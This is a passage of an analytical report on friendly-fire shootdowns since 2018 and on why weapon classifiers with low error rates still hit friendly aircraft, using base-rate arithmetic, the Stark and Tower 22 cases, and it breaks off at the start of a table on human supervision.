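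Stuck Mode 5 replies would be especially dangerous. According to Eyer, Aegis automatically sends a Mode 5 query before every shot and blocks the launch if it gets a valid reply. If the reply got stuck, the check would fail unnoticed, and the crew might take the lack of a block as further evidence that the target was hostile.

Navy officials later confirmed part of this account. One told reporters that the software problem with IFF affected ships "across the board", and another said that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the shootdown. Software therefore probably contributed, but these statements do not confirm that stuck messages hid these jets. Eyer's account of Link 16 is also hard to follow. He reports that the jet was not transmitting on the link at all, but then there would have been no position report to get stuck.

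Some secondary reports are unreliable about equipment failures. The Aviationist says that no mechanical failures contributed, but then lists malfunctions in the ship's IFF system and the Hawkeye's radar. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) repeats a claim that the ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average, without giving a source.

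Eyer calls the shootdown "inevitable" once these faults coincided, but the investigators call it preventable. The investigators have the better argument, because a legal adviser could see the friendly tracks and a shout stopped the attack on the third jet. But the faults had removed most of the automatic protection, so the jets' safety depended on whether tired people who had rarely worked together would challenge the captain within seconds.

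Breaking Defense reports that the crew relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. This was automation bias, though of a slightly different kind from that of the Patriot crews, who had trusted an alarm. Gettysburg's crew trusted equipment that was supposed to identify friendly aircraft but gave no identification.

### What the Navy has not published

The Navy blacked out many of the report's conclusions, the names of those responsible and any punishments. Officials said they had taken action against "all the operators involved". According to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*, the measures could range from making sailors requalify for their duties to proceedings under military law. A senior official said he felt no obligation to publish the results.

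It is also unclear whether the Navy dismissed the captain, Hodges. Air Force Times and TWZ say he was "relieved" in early 2025, a word the Navy uses for both dismissals and routine handovers. The Washington Times reports that he finished a standard two-year tour, and Eyer says the Navy did not fire him.

US Central Command's first statement, on the day of the shootdown, said only that the cruiser had mistakenly hit one F/A-18 (Fortune, 2024). The airmen's accounts later spread on social media. Investigators found that the airmen were upset because nobody seemed to be preventing a repeat or holding anyone accountable.

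## What is known about other military aircraft shot down by their own side since 2018?

The US Navy published a redacted report on the shootdown by USS Gettysburg. For most other aircraft shot down by their own side or an ally since 2018, the public has only official statements, leaks and competing government accounts.

| Aircraft | Date and place | Who fired | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
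| Russian Il-20 | 17 September 2018, off Syria | Syrian S-200 battery | Shooter officially established; cause disputed |
| Indian Mi-17 | 27 February 2019, Budgam, Kashmir | Indian missile unit | Officially established; full inquiry unpublished |
| Russian Su-35 | 28 September 2023, near Tokmak, Ukraine | Russian air defences | British intelligence thinks it highly likely |
| Ukrainian F-16 | 26 August 2024, Ukraine | Possibly a Ukrainian Patriot battery | Disputed |
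| US border agency drone | February 2026, Fort Hancock, Texas | US military laser | Officially established; few details |
| Three US F-15Es | 2 March 2026, Kuwait | Kuwaiti forces, reportedly one F/A-18 | Friendly fire officially established; the F/A-18 reported from unnamed officials |
| US F-16 | 4 December 2026, near the Strait of Hormuz | Another US aircraft, reportedly an F-16 | Preliminary official finding; details from unnamed officials |

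### The Russian Il-20 off Syria

On the evening of 17 September 2018, four Israeli F-16s attacked targets near Latakia, on the Syrian coast. Syrian air defences fired back, and an S-200 missile hit a Russian Il-20 reconnaissance aircraft that was returning to the Russian base at Hmeymim. All 15 people aboard died. Russia, Syria's ally, accepted that a Syrian missile had destroyed the aircraft but blamed Israel.

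Russia's defence ministry first complained that Israel had given only one minute's notice of the strikes, according to The Moscow Times (2018). Days later, it said that the notice had come as the strikes began and that Israel had given a misleading location, which kept the Il-20 from moving to a safe area, according to Israel Defense's *Russia*. The difference between one minute's notice and none hardly matters, because an aircraft flying at 600 kilometres an hour covers only ten kilometres in a minute, and an S-200 can reach more than 200 kilometres.

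The ministry also accused the Israeli pilots of using the Il-20 as cover. It showed slides based on data from a Russian S-400 radar at Hmeymim. According to TASS, the ministry said the Syrian missile was heading for an F-16 when it changed direction and hit the Il-20 at 22:02:45. The ministry said the missile switched targets because the Il-20 reflected radar far more strongly than an F-16, according to Russian Aviation's *Syria downed Il-20 because Israeli F-16s used it as cover* (2018).

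Israel replied that its jets were already back in Israeli airspace when Syria launched the missiles, and that the Il-20 had not been in the area of the operation during the strike. The Israeli statement, quoted in *F-16s Were Already in Israeli Airspace When Syria Hit Russian Aircraft*, accused the Syrian batteries of firing indiscriminately. According to Daily Alert's *Syria Fired Missiles for 40 Minutes after Israeli Strike, Hitting Russian Plane* (2018), the head of Israel's air force later presented findings to his Russian counterpart that the batteries had kept firing for 40 minutes after the first attack.

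The two accounts imply different mistakes. If an F-16 was close to the Il-20, a missile aimed at the fighter could have switched to the larger aircraft's radar reflection, as an S-200 apparently did over the Black Sea in 2001. If the F-16s had already left, the Syrian crew probably mistook the Il-20 for an Israeli jet and fired at it. The Russian radar data could show which mistake occurred, but the ministry chose what to show and had a strong interest in blaming Israel.

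On either account, the Syrians fired without making sure that no Russian aircraft was in danger. Justin Bronk, an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute, thought it very unlikely that Israel had tried to get Syria to shoot down a Russian aircraft, but said the Israelis might have hoped the Il-20's presence would deter the Syrians from firing. He said the S-200 could not distinguish a fighter from a large plane (Business Insider, *Syria's air defenses kill 15 Russian airmen in the latest embarrassing blunder*, 2018).

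A week after the shootdown, Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, announced that Russia would equip Syrian command posts with automated control systems, partly so that they could identify Russian aircraft. This suggests that the Syrian batteries could not already do so reliably.

### The Indian Mi-17 over Budgam

On 27 February 2019, Indian and Pakistani jets fought over Kashmir, a day after India bombed a target inside Pakistan. During the fighting, an Indian air defence unit at Srinagar air base fired an Israeli-made missile at an Indian Air Force Mi-17 helicopter. The helicopter crashed in Budgam district, killing all six people aboard and a civilian on the ground.

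The Air Force admitted in October 2019 that its own missile had hit the helicopter. Its chief, Rakesh Kumar Singh Bhadauria, called the shootdown a big mistake. The Air Force did not publish the court of inquiry's full report, so most of what is known about the causes comes from Indian press accounts of the court's findings.

According to those accounts, the helicopter's IFF was switched off, and communication between the ground staff and the helicopter's crew had broken down. Controllers had reportedly called the helicopter back to the base when the alert began, instead of sending it somewhere safe. It was therefore flying low and slowly, without an IFF reply, towards an airfield that was expecting an attack, and the missile unit may have taken it for a drone.

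The missing IFF reply can explain why the missile unit could not recognise the helicopter electronically, but controllers at the base were in contact with the helicopter, which had taken off from Srinagar that morning. The unit needed to hear from those controllers, who were on the same airfield. Iran's air defences had a similar problem a year later, when one part of the network cleared Flight PS752 to start its engines and another part shot it down.

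The inquiry reportedly blamed five officers, which suggests it attributed the shootdown to failures of command as well as equipment. In 2023 a court martial reportedly recommended dismissing the base's chief operations officer, who challenged the proceedings in court.

### Russian and Ukrainian losses in Ukraine

Both sides in the war in Ukraine have shot at their own aircraft, but each has reasons to exaggerate the other's mistakes. One of the better-supported Russian cases is a Su-35 fighter that crashed near the occupied town of Tokmak on 28 September 2023. British military intelligence judged it highly likely that Russian air defences had shot it down. The jet was about 20 kilometres behind the front, near a probable Russian headquarters site, where missile crews would have been on high alert for Ukrainian strikes.

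There is also strong evidence that a Russian fighter shot down a Russian S-70 combat drone over eastern Ukraine in October 2024, because people filmed it and Ukrainian forces recovered the wreckage. But the pilot apparently shot it down on purpose after its operators lost control of it, rather than misidentifying it.

The Ukrainian case is less certain. On 26 August 2024 Russia attacked Ukraine with more than 200 missiles and drones. Ukraine sent up some of the F-16s it had received weeks earlier, and one crashed, killing its pilot, Oleksiy Mes. According to the Ukrainian military, he had shot down several targets and was approaching another when controllers lost contact with him.

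Mariana Bezuhla, a member of the Ukrainian parliament, said that a Ukrainian Patriot battery had shot down the F-16 because units had failed to coordinate. The air force commander, Mykola Oleshchuk, denounced her for saying so. President Volodymyr Zelensky dismissed Oleshchuk on 30 August, the day after the military announced the loss. Many people took the dismissal as confirmation of Bezuhla's claim, but the defence minister said the dismissal and the loss of the aircraft were separate matters. Unnamed Western officials told reporters that friendly fire, mechanical failure and pilot error were all possible causes.

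A Patriot hit is plausible. A fighter chasing a cruise missile has to fly close to it, so an interceptor fired at the missile could pass near both. In 2003 a Patriot interceptor fired at a missile that did not exist hit an American F/A-18. Ukraine was also trying to coordinate Soviet-made and Western air defences while introducing a new type of aircraft.

But none of this is evidence about what hit Mes's jet, or whether anything did. The battery's recorded data and metal fragments in the wreckage could establish this, and Ukraine presumably has both, but no published finding appears to have settled it.

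### The border agency drone in Texas

In February 2026 the US military used a laser to shoot down a US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) drone near Fort Hancock, a small Texas town on the border with Mexico. The weapon was a LOCUST, made by AeroVironment for use against small drones, according to Altman and Newdick (2026), in *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small*.

The Defense Department, CBP and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) confirmed in a joint statement that the military had acted against a "seemingly threatening" drone in military airspace. The statement did not identify the drone's owner. That information came from members of Congress, whom the government had notified, and from federal officials.

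Los Angeles Times' *U.S. military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) dates the shot to Thursday 26 February, while CBS News' *Pentagon shoots down Customs and Border Protection drone in Texas* dates it to Wednesday 25 February. Wednesday is more likely, because Congress heard about the shot and the FAA restricted the airspace on Thursday, and a reporter could easily have assumed that the shot happened the same day.

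CBP had not told the Pentagon that its drone would be in the area, according to CBS News' *Military laser misfire downs CBP drone in West Texas*. Advance notice matters especially for small drones because they generally carry no military IFF transponder. A laser crew may have little besides a drone's location and behaviour to identify its owner, and border patrol drones and smugglers' drones may both fly along the border. The public accounts do not cover what the crew saw or whether software had labelled the drone as a threat.

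About two weeks earlier, CBP had fired the same type of weapon, a LOCUST laser borrowed from the Army, at an object near El Paso that it took for a drug cartel's drone. Several news organisations reported that the object was a party balloon, though the Los Angeles Times wrote that the laser hit nothing. CBP had not coordinated with the FAA, which closed the airspace over El Paso to protect airliners. The closure was supposed to last ten days, but the FAA lifted it after about eight hours, according to Muntean, Skores and Dautrich (2026), in *Pentagon shoots down US Customs and Border Protection drone with laser system*.

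CBP operated the laser in the first incident and the targeted drone in the second. Three Democratic members of Congress blamed the White House for avoiding a bill that would have trained operators of anti-drone weapons and improved coordination between the agencies. Senator Tammy Duckworth called for a joint investigation by the inspectors general of the three departments involved. The military kept using lasers on the border and had disabled three more drones by early September, according to Texas Public Radio's *U.S. military uses laser to disable 3 drones along Texas-Mexico border* (2026).

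### Three American F-15Es over Kuwait

At about 7 a.m. on 2 March 2026, the third day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US Air Force F-15E Strike Eagles over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. Some accounts date the incident to 1 March because it was still that evening in Washington.

US Central Command's statement *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the shootdown to "Kuwaiti air defenses" and says that Kuwait acknowledged the incident. It says the shootdown happened during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port the day before, so Kuwaiti forces had good reason to be nervous.

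"Air defenses" can mean fighters that defend a country's airspace as well as missiles fired from the ground. On 3 March, people familiar with the episode told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*) that ground fire was no longer the leading theory and that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18. The Wall Street Journal then cited three unnamed sources who said a single F/A-18 had shot down all three F-15s with three missiles. Central Command declined to comment on the Kuwaiti aircraft's suspected role.

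The physical evidence supports the press reports. A video shows one F-15E falling with its engines on fire and both vertical tails missing. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) argues that a heavy surface-to-air missile would usually do more damage. The survival of six people from the three jets also suggests that small warheads exploded near the tails, as would happen with heat-seeking missiles fired from behind. These missiles home in on engine heat and send out no radar signal, so the American crews may not have known they were under attack. However, The War Zone could not rule out ground fire, and the damage alone is not enough to establish which aircraft fired or how many were involved.

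It is harder to explain why a pilot would have taken the F-15Es for Iranian aircraft. A former US Air Force fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he found it hard to see how anyone could make that mistake. He said pilots should first query an unknown aircraft by IFF and, if they get no friendly reply, fly close enough to look at it. He added that flying without a working transponder would not by itself justify an attack. It is not clear whether the F-15Es had their IFF on.

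The choice of weapon may have made it easier to skip the first step. A pilot can use the fighter's radar to point a Sidewinder, a common heat-seeking missile, at a target already checked by IFF. But the missile's seeker can also find a target without the radar, as Sandboxx's *American F-15 pilot was shot down twice during Operation Epic Fury* explains. No public evidence shows which method the Kuwaiti pilot used or confirms that the missiles were Sidewinders.

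In June, three men whom Iranian state television presented as pilots gave a possible reason for the confusion. They said they had attacked Camp Buehring, an American base in northern Kuwait, in two F-5 fighters, flying below 50 feet without using their radios. They said the raid had confused the Kuwaitis so much that a Kuwaiti fighter shot down the F-15Es. Binnie (2026), in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, notes that the men's faces were hidden and their flight suits had no insignia.

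Central Command's statement gives the claim some support, because it lists attacks by Iranian aircraft separately from those by drones. A raid by crewed jets would also explain the mistake better than a drone attack alone, since a Kuwaiti pilot who had heard that Iranian fighters were in the area might have expected to meet one. But the Iranian pilots could not have known what the Kuwaiti pilot was thinking, and by June the press had already reported that a Kuwaiti fighter was responsible.

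If one pilot did fire all three missiles, a single error may have caused all three losses. Once the pilot had decided that one aircraft was hostile, the others flying with it would have seemed hostile too. The published accounts do not include the time between the shots, so it is unclear whether a controller could have stopped the second or third.

No official finding on the cause had appeared by late September, when Valduga (2026) wrote in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that public information still did not fully explain the misidentification. Sources told CBS News that one of the American pilots was shot down again about a month after the incident in Kuwait, when an Iranian surface-to-air missile hit his jet over Iran (*Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down*).

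### What share of the American losses was friendly fire?

The Congressional Research Service, which prepares reports for the US Congress, keeps a list of American aircraft lost or damaged in the war. It had counted 42 by May. The 5 October version, *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), lists 81, including 45 MQ-9 Reaper drones. The researchers work from news reports and official statements and have no access to classified damage assessments, according to Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026).

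The list of 81 aircraft includes only five crewed fighters and attack jets that were destroyed: four F-15Es and an A-10. An ally shot down three of the five, all F-15Es. Most of the list consists of drones, aircraft damaged on the ground, and aircraft that survived.

That proportion is high because all three jets were shot down in one incident, while American pilots had flown a great many missions over and around Iran with few losses. When the enemy shoots down few aircraft, a single mistake by an ally can account for most of the total, so the proportion does not mean that allies were generally more dangerous to American pilots than Iran was.

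### The F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz

On 4 December 2026 a US Air Force F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz, off the coast of Oman. The pilot ejected, and an uncrewed American boat picked him up. President Donald Trump said that day that the jet might have been hit or had a mechanical problem.

Central Command gave its first public explanation two days later, according to *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026). Its preliminary finding was that the pilot had ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". It said the incident followed several Iranian drone and missile attacks on merchant ships and American forces, and that a full investigation was under way. It did not name the other aircraft's type or the weapon. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reports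 that it was unclear whether anything had hit the F-16 directly.

The other details come from unnamed officials. One told The New York Times that a second F-16 on patrol might have locked on to the jet by mistake while Iran was firing at American surveillance drones. The jet that crashed was trying to intercept an Iranian cruise missile at the time, according to Anews' *US military probes possible friendly fire in F-16 crash* (2026), which summarised the report. Another official said that sensors had detected no electronic sign of hostile fire. That is weak evidence against an Iranian attack, because a heat-seeking missile might not have produced such a sign.

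An Iranian military spokesman also said, before Central Command did, that another American jet had shot down the F-16. The statement is some evidence of friendly fire because Iran could have said that its own air defences had shot the F-16 down, although it also had an obvious interest in embarrassing the United States.

If the account of the cruise missile is right, the mistake could have happened in at least two ways. The second pilot may have taken the F-16 for an enemy, or he may have been trying to hit the same cruise missile and locked on to the wrong object. The second error would resemble the theory about the Ukrainian F-16 in 2024, except that the shot came from a fighter instead of a Patriot battery. Better IFF might prevent the first error, but the second would also call for a rule about who attacks which missile, and from where.

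### "Incorrect targeting"

On the day Central Command announced its finding, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting" when friendly units attack American or allied forces, according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*. Parnell argued that there is nothing friendly about friendly fire and that troops deserve accurate terms.

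"Friendly fire" is an odd phrase, but it makes clear that the shooter and the victim were on the same side. "Incorrect targeting" leaves that out. In ordinary English, it would describe the attack on Iran Air Flight 655 equally well, though the Pentagon's definition does not cover civilian victims. It also suggests that somebody or something chose the victim as a target, which was not true of USS Missouri in 1991.

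### When a pilot fires

A fighter pilot shot down the aircraft in the Kuwaiti case, and probably in the one near Hormuz. No air defence battery had fired automatically or recommended the target. Pilots can often fly closer and look, which a Patriot crew in a windowless shelter cannot do.

Pilots can misidentify an aircraft even after looking at it. The best-documented example is from 1994. On 14 April, two American F-15s patrolling northern Iraq found two US Army Black Hawk helicopters. The pilots queried them by IFF without getting a reliable friendly reply, flew past to look at them, mistook them for Soviet-made Hinds and shot them both down. All 26 people aboard died. Some of the crew of the American radar aircraft controlling the area had known about the helicopters.

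These cases show that misidentification remains a danger when a person rather than a machine decides to fire. They share several causes with the ground-based cases, such as missing IFF replies, information that did not reach the shooter, and an expectation of attack. But they cannot show whether pilots make more or fewer mistakes than automated batteries, because nobody has published how often either encounters a friendly aircraft and correctly holds fire.

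The pilots were also using automation. A modern fighter's computer combines radar, IFF and data-link reports into symbols on a display, and a missile's seeker selects what to follow after the pilot fires. Neither the United States nor Kuwait has published what the pilots saw on their displays, so software cannot be ruled out as a factor in either of the 2026 shootdowns.

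## Why do systems that rarely err still shoot at friends?

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, and American Patriot batteries shot down two of the aircraft, or one for every 20,500 flights. At that rate, a pilot who made 30 flights would have about a one in 680 chance of being shot down by a Patriot. But the American crews fired only 11 times, so 18 per cent of their engagements hit friendly aircraft.

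The rate per flight is less certain, because not every flight came within a Patriot radar's coverage. The U.S. Army (2004) counted 54 American and coalition batteries spread over eight countries, and some were presumably far from the main flight routes. If only a quarter of the flights came within coverage, Patriot shot down about one in 5,100 of them. But one battery could track the same aircraft several times, and several batteries could track it at once. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so that even a very unlikely failure could end in a shootdown.

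### When most alarms are false

When enemy missiles are scarce, a system that rarely misidentifies friendly aircraft can still fire a large share of its shots at them. Statisticians call enemy missiles' share of everything in the sky the base rate. In 2003 Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles among 41,000 friendly flights, or about one missile for every 4,600 flights.

A hypothetical system might correctly label 99 per cent of ballistic missiles and mislabel one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile. Over the whole war, it would raise about 8.9 true alarms (99 per cent of the nine missiles) and 4.1 false ones, so 68 per cent of its alarms would be true. If it mislabelled one flight in 1,000, it would still label 99.9 per cent of friendly flights correctly, but most of its alarms would be false.

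| Friendly flights mislabelled | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 8.9 | 0.4 | 96% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8.9 | 4.1 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.9 | 41 | 18% |

Bayes' rule expresses the same calculation as a formula:

P(missile | alarm) = P(alarm | missile) × P(missile) ÷ P(alarm)

The left-hand side is the probability that an alarm is real. P(alarm | missile) is the share of missiles that the system detects, 0.99. P(missile) is the base rate, about 0.00022. P(alarm) is the rate of all alarms, true and false, about 0.00032 if the system mislabels one flight in 10,000. The result is 0.68. A crew who know that their system detects 99 per cent of missiles could easily assume that 99 per cent of its alarms are real, when only about 68 per cent are.

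By coincidence, the 18 per cent in the table equals the share of Patriot's shots that hit friends. In the real war, 82 per cent of Patriot's shots were at real missiles. The imaginary system would match that 82 per cent if it mislabelled about one flight in 20,500. Patriot's software probably made errors more often than that, because crews did not fire at every false missile on their screens.

The result also depends on which missiles are included. US Central Command told the Arms Control Association that Patriot crews had not fired at six more Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land. Including those six would raise the 68 per cent figure to 78 and the 18 per cent figure to 27.

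In a different war, the same system's alarms could be very reliable. Suppose an enemy fires 30 missiles while 100 friendly aircraft are in the air. Even if the system mistook one in every 1,000 friendly flights for a missile, it would raise about 30 true alarms and an average of 0.1 false ones. A crew could then sensibly fire at everything the system labelled a missile.

The Tornado case is at the other extreme. The system reported an anti-radiation missile, a weapon usually launched by aircraft, and Iraq's aircraft never flew. The base rate for such missiles from Iraq was therefore close to zero, so almost any alarm about one would have been false, however good the software was. Nobody could be sure of this in the first days of the invasion, but commanders knew the coalition had far more aircraft in the sky than Iraq. An anti-radiation missile did hit a Patriot radar the next day, but an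 American F-16 had fired it.

### What a second check adds

Suppose the crew of the system that mislabels one flight in 1,000 can check each alarm with a second sensor, which confirms 95 per cent of real missiles and wrongly confirms 10 per cent of false alarms. If the system and the sensor make errors for unrelated reasons, only about four of the 41 false alarms pass the check. Real missiles then make up 67 per cent of confirmed alarms, compared with 18 per cent of alarms before the check. However, the crew would also wrongly reject an average of about 0.5 real missiles over the war.

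The check is much less useful if the same thing can fool both sensors. Suppose half the false alarms come from interference that affects both. All of those false alarms pass the check, along with about two of the others, so only 27 per cent of the confirmed alarms are real. This may have happened near Karbala, if Postol is right that interference between Patriot radars produced the false missile that two batteries reported.

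Even unrelated failures coincide if there are enough flights. If software mislabelled one flight in 1,000 and IFF failed on one in 20, both would fail on about one flight in 20,000. These rates are invented, but the Tornado did suffer both failures at once. The Defense Science Board thought the coalition needed better IFF and other protection, such as safe corridors for returning aircraft. A corridor helps because an aircraft can be recognised by its position even if its transponder fails.

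A human operator can also be a second check. The US Army no longer uses Patriot's automatic mode because of past friendly fire, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), though the system still has it. But an operator who authorises each shot adds little protection if the software's label is his only information about the target.

### Why no setting prevents both kinds of error

Classification software typically measures how closely a track resembles a missile and raises an alarm when the resemblance exceeds a threshold. Suppose a ship's software uses only speed and labels anything approaching at more than 240 metres a second as an anti-ship missile. It would also label a jet returning to its carrier at 250. Raising the threshold to 260 would protect the jet, but the software would then miss a missile flying at 255.

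Some jets fly faster than some missiles, so moving the speed threshold to reduce false alarms means missing more attacks, and the reverse. Adding height, course and IFF replies reduces the overlap between jets and missiles but seldom removes it. For example, a strike jet returning to its carrier and a missile attacking the carrier both fly towards it. In 2024, the crew of USS Gettysburg mistook a returning US jet for a missile and shot it down.

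Sometimes the measurements are misleading. Interference can produce a false track that moves like a missile, and no threshold for speed or height will exclude it. Measurements can also be correct but belong to another aircraft, as may have happened on USS Vincennes.

Small, slow drones are hard to identify because they resemble harmless things. Radar software often discards small, slow objects so that birds do not fill the screen. This filter may also remove a drone, but loosening it to keep the drone leaves the crew with many birds to examine.

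The best place for the threshold depends on the cost of each error. If *p* is the probability that a target is really a missile, firing does less harm on average than holding fire when

*p* > cost of hitting a friend ÷ (cost of hitting a friend + cost of missing a missile).

Suppose a missed missile would kill 20 people and a mistaken shot would kill two. By this arithmetic, a crew should fire whenever the chance that an alarm is real exceeds 2 ÷ 22, or about 9 per cent. In the example with one error in 1,000 flights, 18 per cent of alarms are real, so the crew should fire at every one. It would shoot down 41 friendly aircraft and kill 82 people to stop missiles that would have killed about 178.

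No air force would accept that, and the calculation is questionable. It assumes every missile would hit a crowded place, though several of Iraq's missiles were not heading for anything Patriot had to defend. It also leaves out how pilots and commanders would respond to the first few losses. In 2003, two shootdowns led the Air Force to bar Patriot crews from firing without permission.

Most importantly, the calculation allows only two choices, firing or doing nothing. A crew with time can also query the aircraft again, call a headquarters or wait to see whether the label changes, as the Tornado's label probably would have.

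### USS Stark, 1987

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter hit the American frigate USS Stark with two Exocet anti-ship missiles as it patrolled the central Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp investigated the attack. The U.S. Navy (2018) released a copy of his report with nearly all of his opinions blacked out but most of the timeline left in.

Stark's crew knew the aircraft was an Iraqi F-1 and had reported it as one to headquarters. An American radar plane had also been tracking it. But the crew was wrong about what the pilot would do.

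| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:58 | Stark's radar picks up the aircraft |
| 21:03 | An operator asks to send a radio warning at 43 nautical miles; the officer in charge of the control room says, "No, wait" |
| 21:05 | The aircraft turns towards the ship at about 32 miles; nobody in the control room notices |
| 21:07 | It fires the first missile; the officer notices the turn and sends for the captain |
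| 21:08 | It fires the second missile; Stark sends two radio warnings |
| 21:09 | Both missiles hit, 20 to 30 seconds apart |

Stark's crew had some reason to expect the jet to fly past. According to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, a professional association for naval officers, Iraq had flown 330 such missions in the previous nine months, and neither Iraq nor Iran had attacked an American warship. But those missions had hit 40 ships, about one for every eight flights, and the crew had been briefed that indiscriminate attacks were a significant danger. The lack of attacks on American warships was reassuring only if Iraqi pilots could tell an American frigate from any other ship on radar. This pilot apparently could not, so the attack was probably also a case of mistaken identity.

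Even a low base rate should have mattered less as new evidence arrived. The fighter's radar locked on to Stark at about 21:02, and the aircraft turned towards the ship three minutes later. Either event could have prompted the crew to reconsider.

Fear of false alarms had also made Stark's crew slower to react. The operator of the equipment that detects missile radars had switched off its audible alarm because it went off too easily and distracted him. In the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, the ship's captain, Glenn Brindel, said the crew normally kept the Phalanx gun in manual because in automatic it might fire at harmless low-flying aircraft. That worry was reasonable given how Phalanx works, but during the attack the gun was only on standby, and its operator had gone to the toilet.

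Sharp found that the Stark's weapons could have defended it if the crew had used them properly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. Automatic fire might still not have saved the ship. The missiles may have come in along the edge of the gun's blind zone, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's article, and it is unclear whether the ship's sensors detected them in time.

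Three days earlier, another American ship had shown that a crew has options between firing and waiting. When an Iraqi Mirage came within 39 miles of the destroyer USS Coontz, the crew asked the pilot to identify himself, turned the ship so that its weapons could bear, loaded a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. The jet never turned towards them. If it had posed no threat, these precautions would have done almost no harm.

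### Tower 22 and Port Shuaiba

On 28 January 2024, a drone launched by an Iranian-backed militia killed three American soldiers and wounded more than 70 people at Tower 22, a small base in Jordan. The next day, American officials said the base might have confused the drone with an American one returning at the same time (PBS NewsHour, *Enemy drone that killed American troops in Jordan*, 2024). About a week later, the military's initial assessment was instead that the drone had probably flown too low to detect (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected*).

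The Army's full inquiry supports neither version. Stars and Stripes (2025) carried a Washington Post account of the report, which runs to more than 4,500 pages, though the Army withheld over half of them. At 05:31 an unknown object appeared on radar, approaching from the south, while the night crew and their best camera were following the American drone as it came in to land. Four minutes later the attacking drone exploded in the living quarters. Investigators blamed the crew for failing to "interrogate or assess" the object, so the crew never identified it, rather than mistaking it for a friend.

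The soldiers on watch said they had not seen the drone on their screens. They remembered two objects, which they had taken for birds or thought too far away to matter. Their radars did not classify objects as drones, and the Army had turned down requests for a better radar and for a system that could shoot drones down.

The base had only electronic jamming equipment to use against drones, but somebody could have ordered everyone to take cover. The threshold for sounding an alarm should be far lower than the threshold for firing, because a false alarm would have made 350 people lose some sleep, while an unnecessary missile can kill a pilot. The case for a low alarm threshold was stronger here because an intelligence report about 90 minutes earlier had warned of a possible attack. The threshold can't be too low, though, because people stop responding to alarms that sound too often, like the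 operator on Stark who turned his off.

Even a very low threshold would not have helped at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, where an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers on 1 March 2026. The Army found that no radar had detected the drone and no alarm had sounded, according to The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). Software cannot misclassify an object that the sensors have not found, so this was a failure of detection. Arab News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses* reported that an American official had identified the drone as a jet-powered Shahed. The soldiers had been in bunkers since 7 a.m. and came out after an all-clear at about 9:38, roughly 20 minutes before the drone hit.

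Kuwaiti forces were still on edge the morning after a deadly drone strike when they saw three American F-15Es on radar and shot them down, according to a Wall Street Journal source cited in The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026). It made sense to expect another attack, but the strike was much stronger evidence that more drones were coming than that an approaching fighter was Iranian.

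The attack on Stark may have had a similar effect. The Navy changed its rules of engagement in the Gulf afterwards, and less than 14 months later Vincennes shot down an airliner there. Captain Rogers of Vincennes knew that Stark's crew had waited and that their ship had been hit. But the attack on Stark cannot explain the shootdown by itself, because Fogarty's inquiry found many other causes.

### What a good test result would mean

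Better software would help, but the base rate also makes test results easy to misread. A new classifier might be right 99 per cent of the time in a test with equal numbers of missiles and friendly aircraft. If it then mislabelled one friendly flight in 100 in a war like that of 2003, it would raise 410 false alarms and about nine true ones, so only about 2 per cent of its alarms would be real.

Proving that a classifier is good enough takes a very large test. If a system mislabels one friendly track in 10,000, its probability of getting through *n* independent tracks without a mistake is 0.9999^*n*, which falls below 5 per cent only at about 30,000 tracks. Engineers would therefore need about 30,000 friendly tracks without an error to be reasonably confident that the true rate was below one in 10,000. A small test cannot rule out a problem, though it can reveal one, as an exercise did in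 2000 when Patriot targeted friendly aircraft.

The tracks also have to resemble those the system will meet in war. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), an opinion essay, argues that errors like Patriot's can now be hidden in the training data and internal settings of AI models. Such errors could be harder to find. Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were explicit enough for the British inquiry to judge them too broad, but a model trained on examples may have no explicit criteria to inspect. If its training data include few friendly jets descending with a failed transponder, a test that uses similar data will probably miss the error.

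## How much can a human supervisor prevent?

Even good software raises false alarms. To tell them from real ones, a supervisor needs time to look at the case, information that does not depend on the alarm, and practice in judging doubtful cases. The supervisor also needs the authority to stop the weapon.

| Case | Time | Independent information | Authority to stop the weapon | Practice with doubtful cases |
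|---|---|---|---|---|
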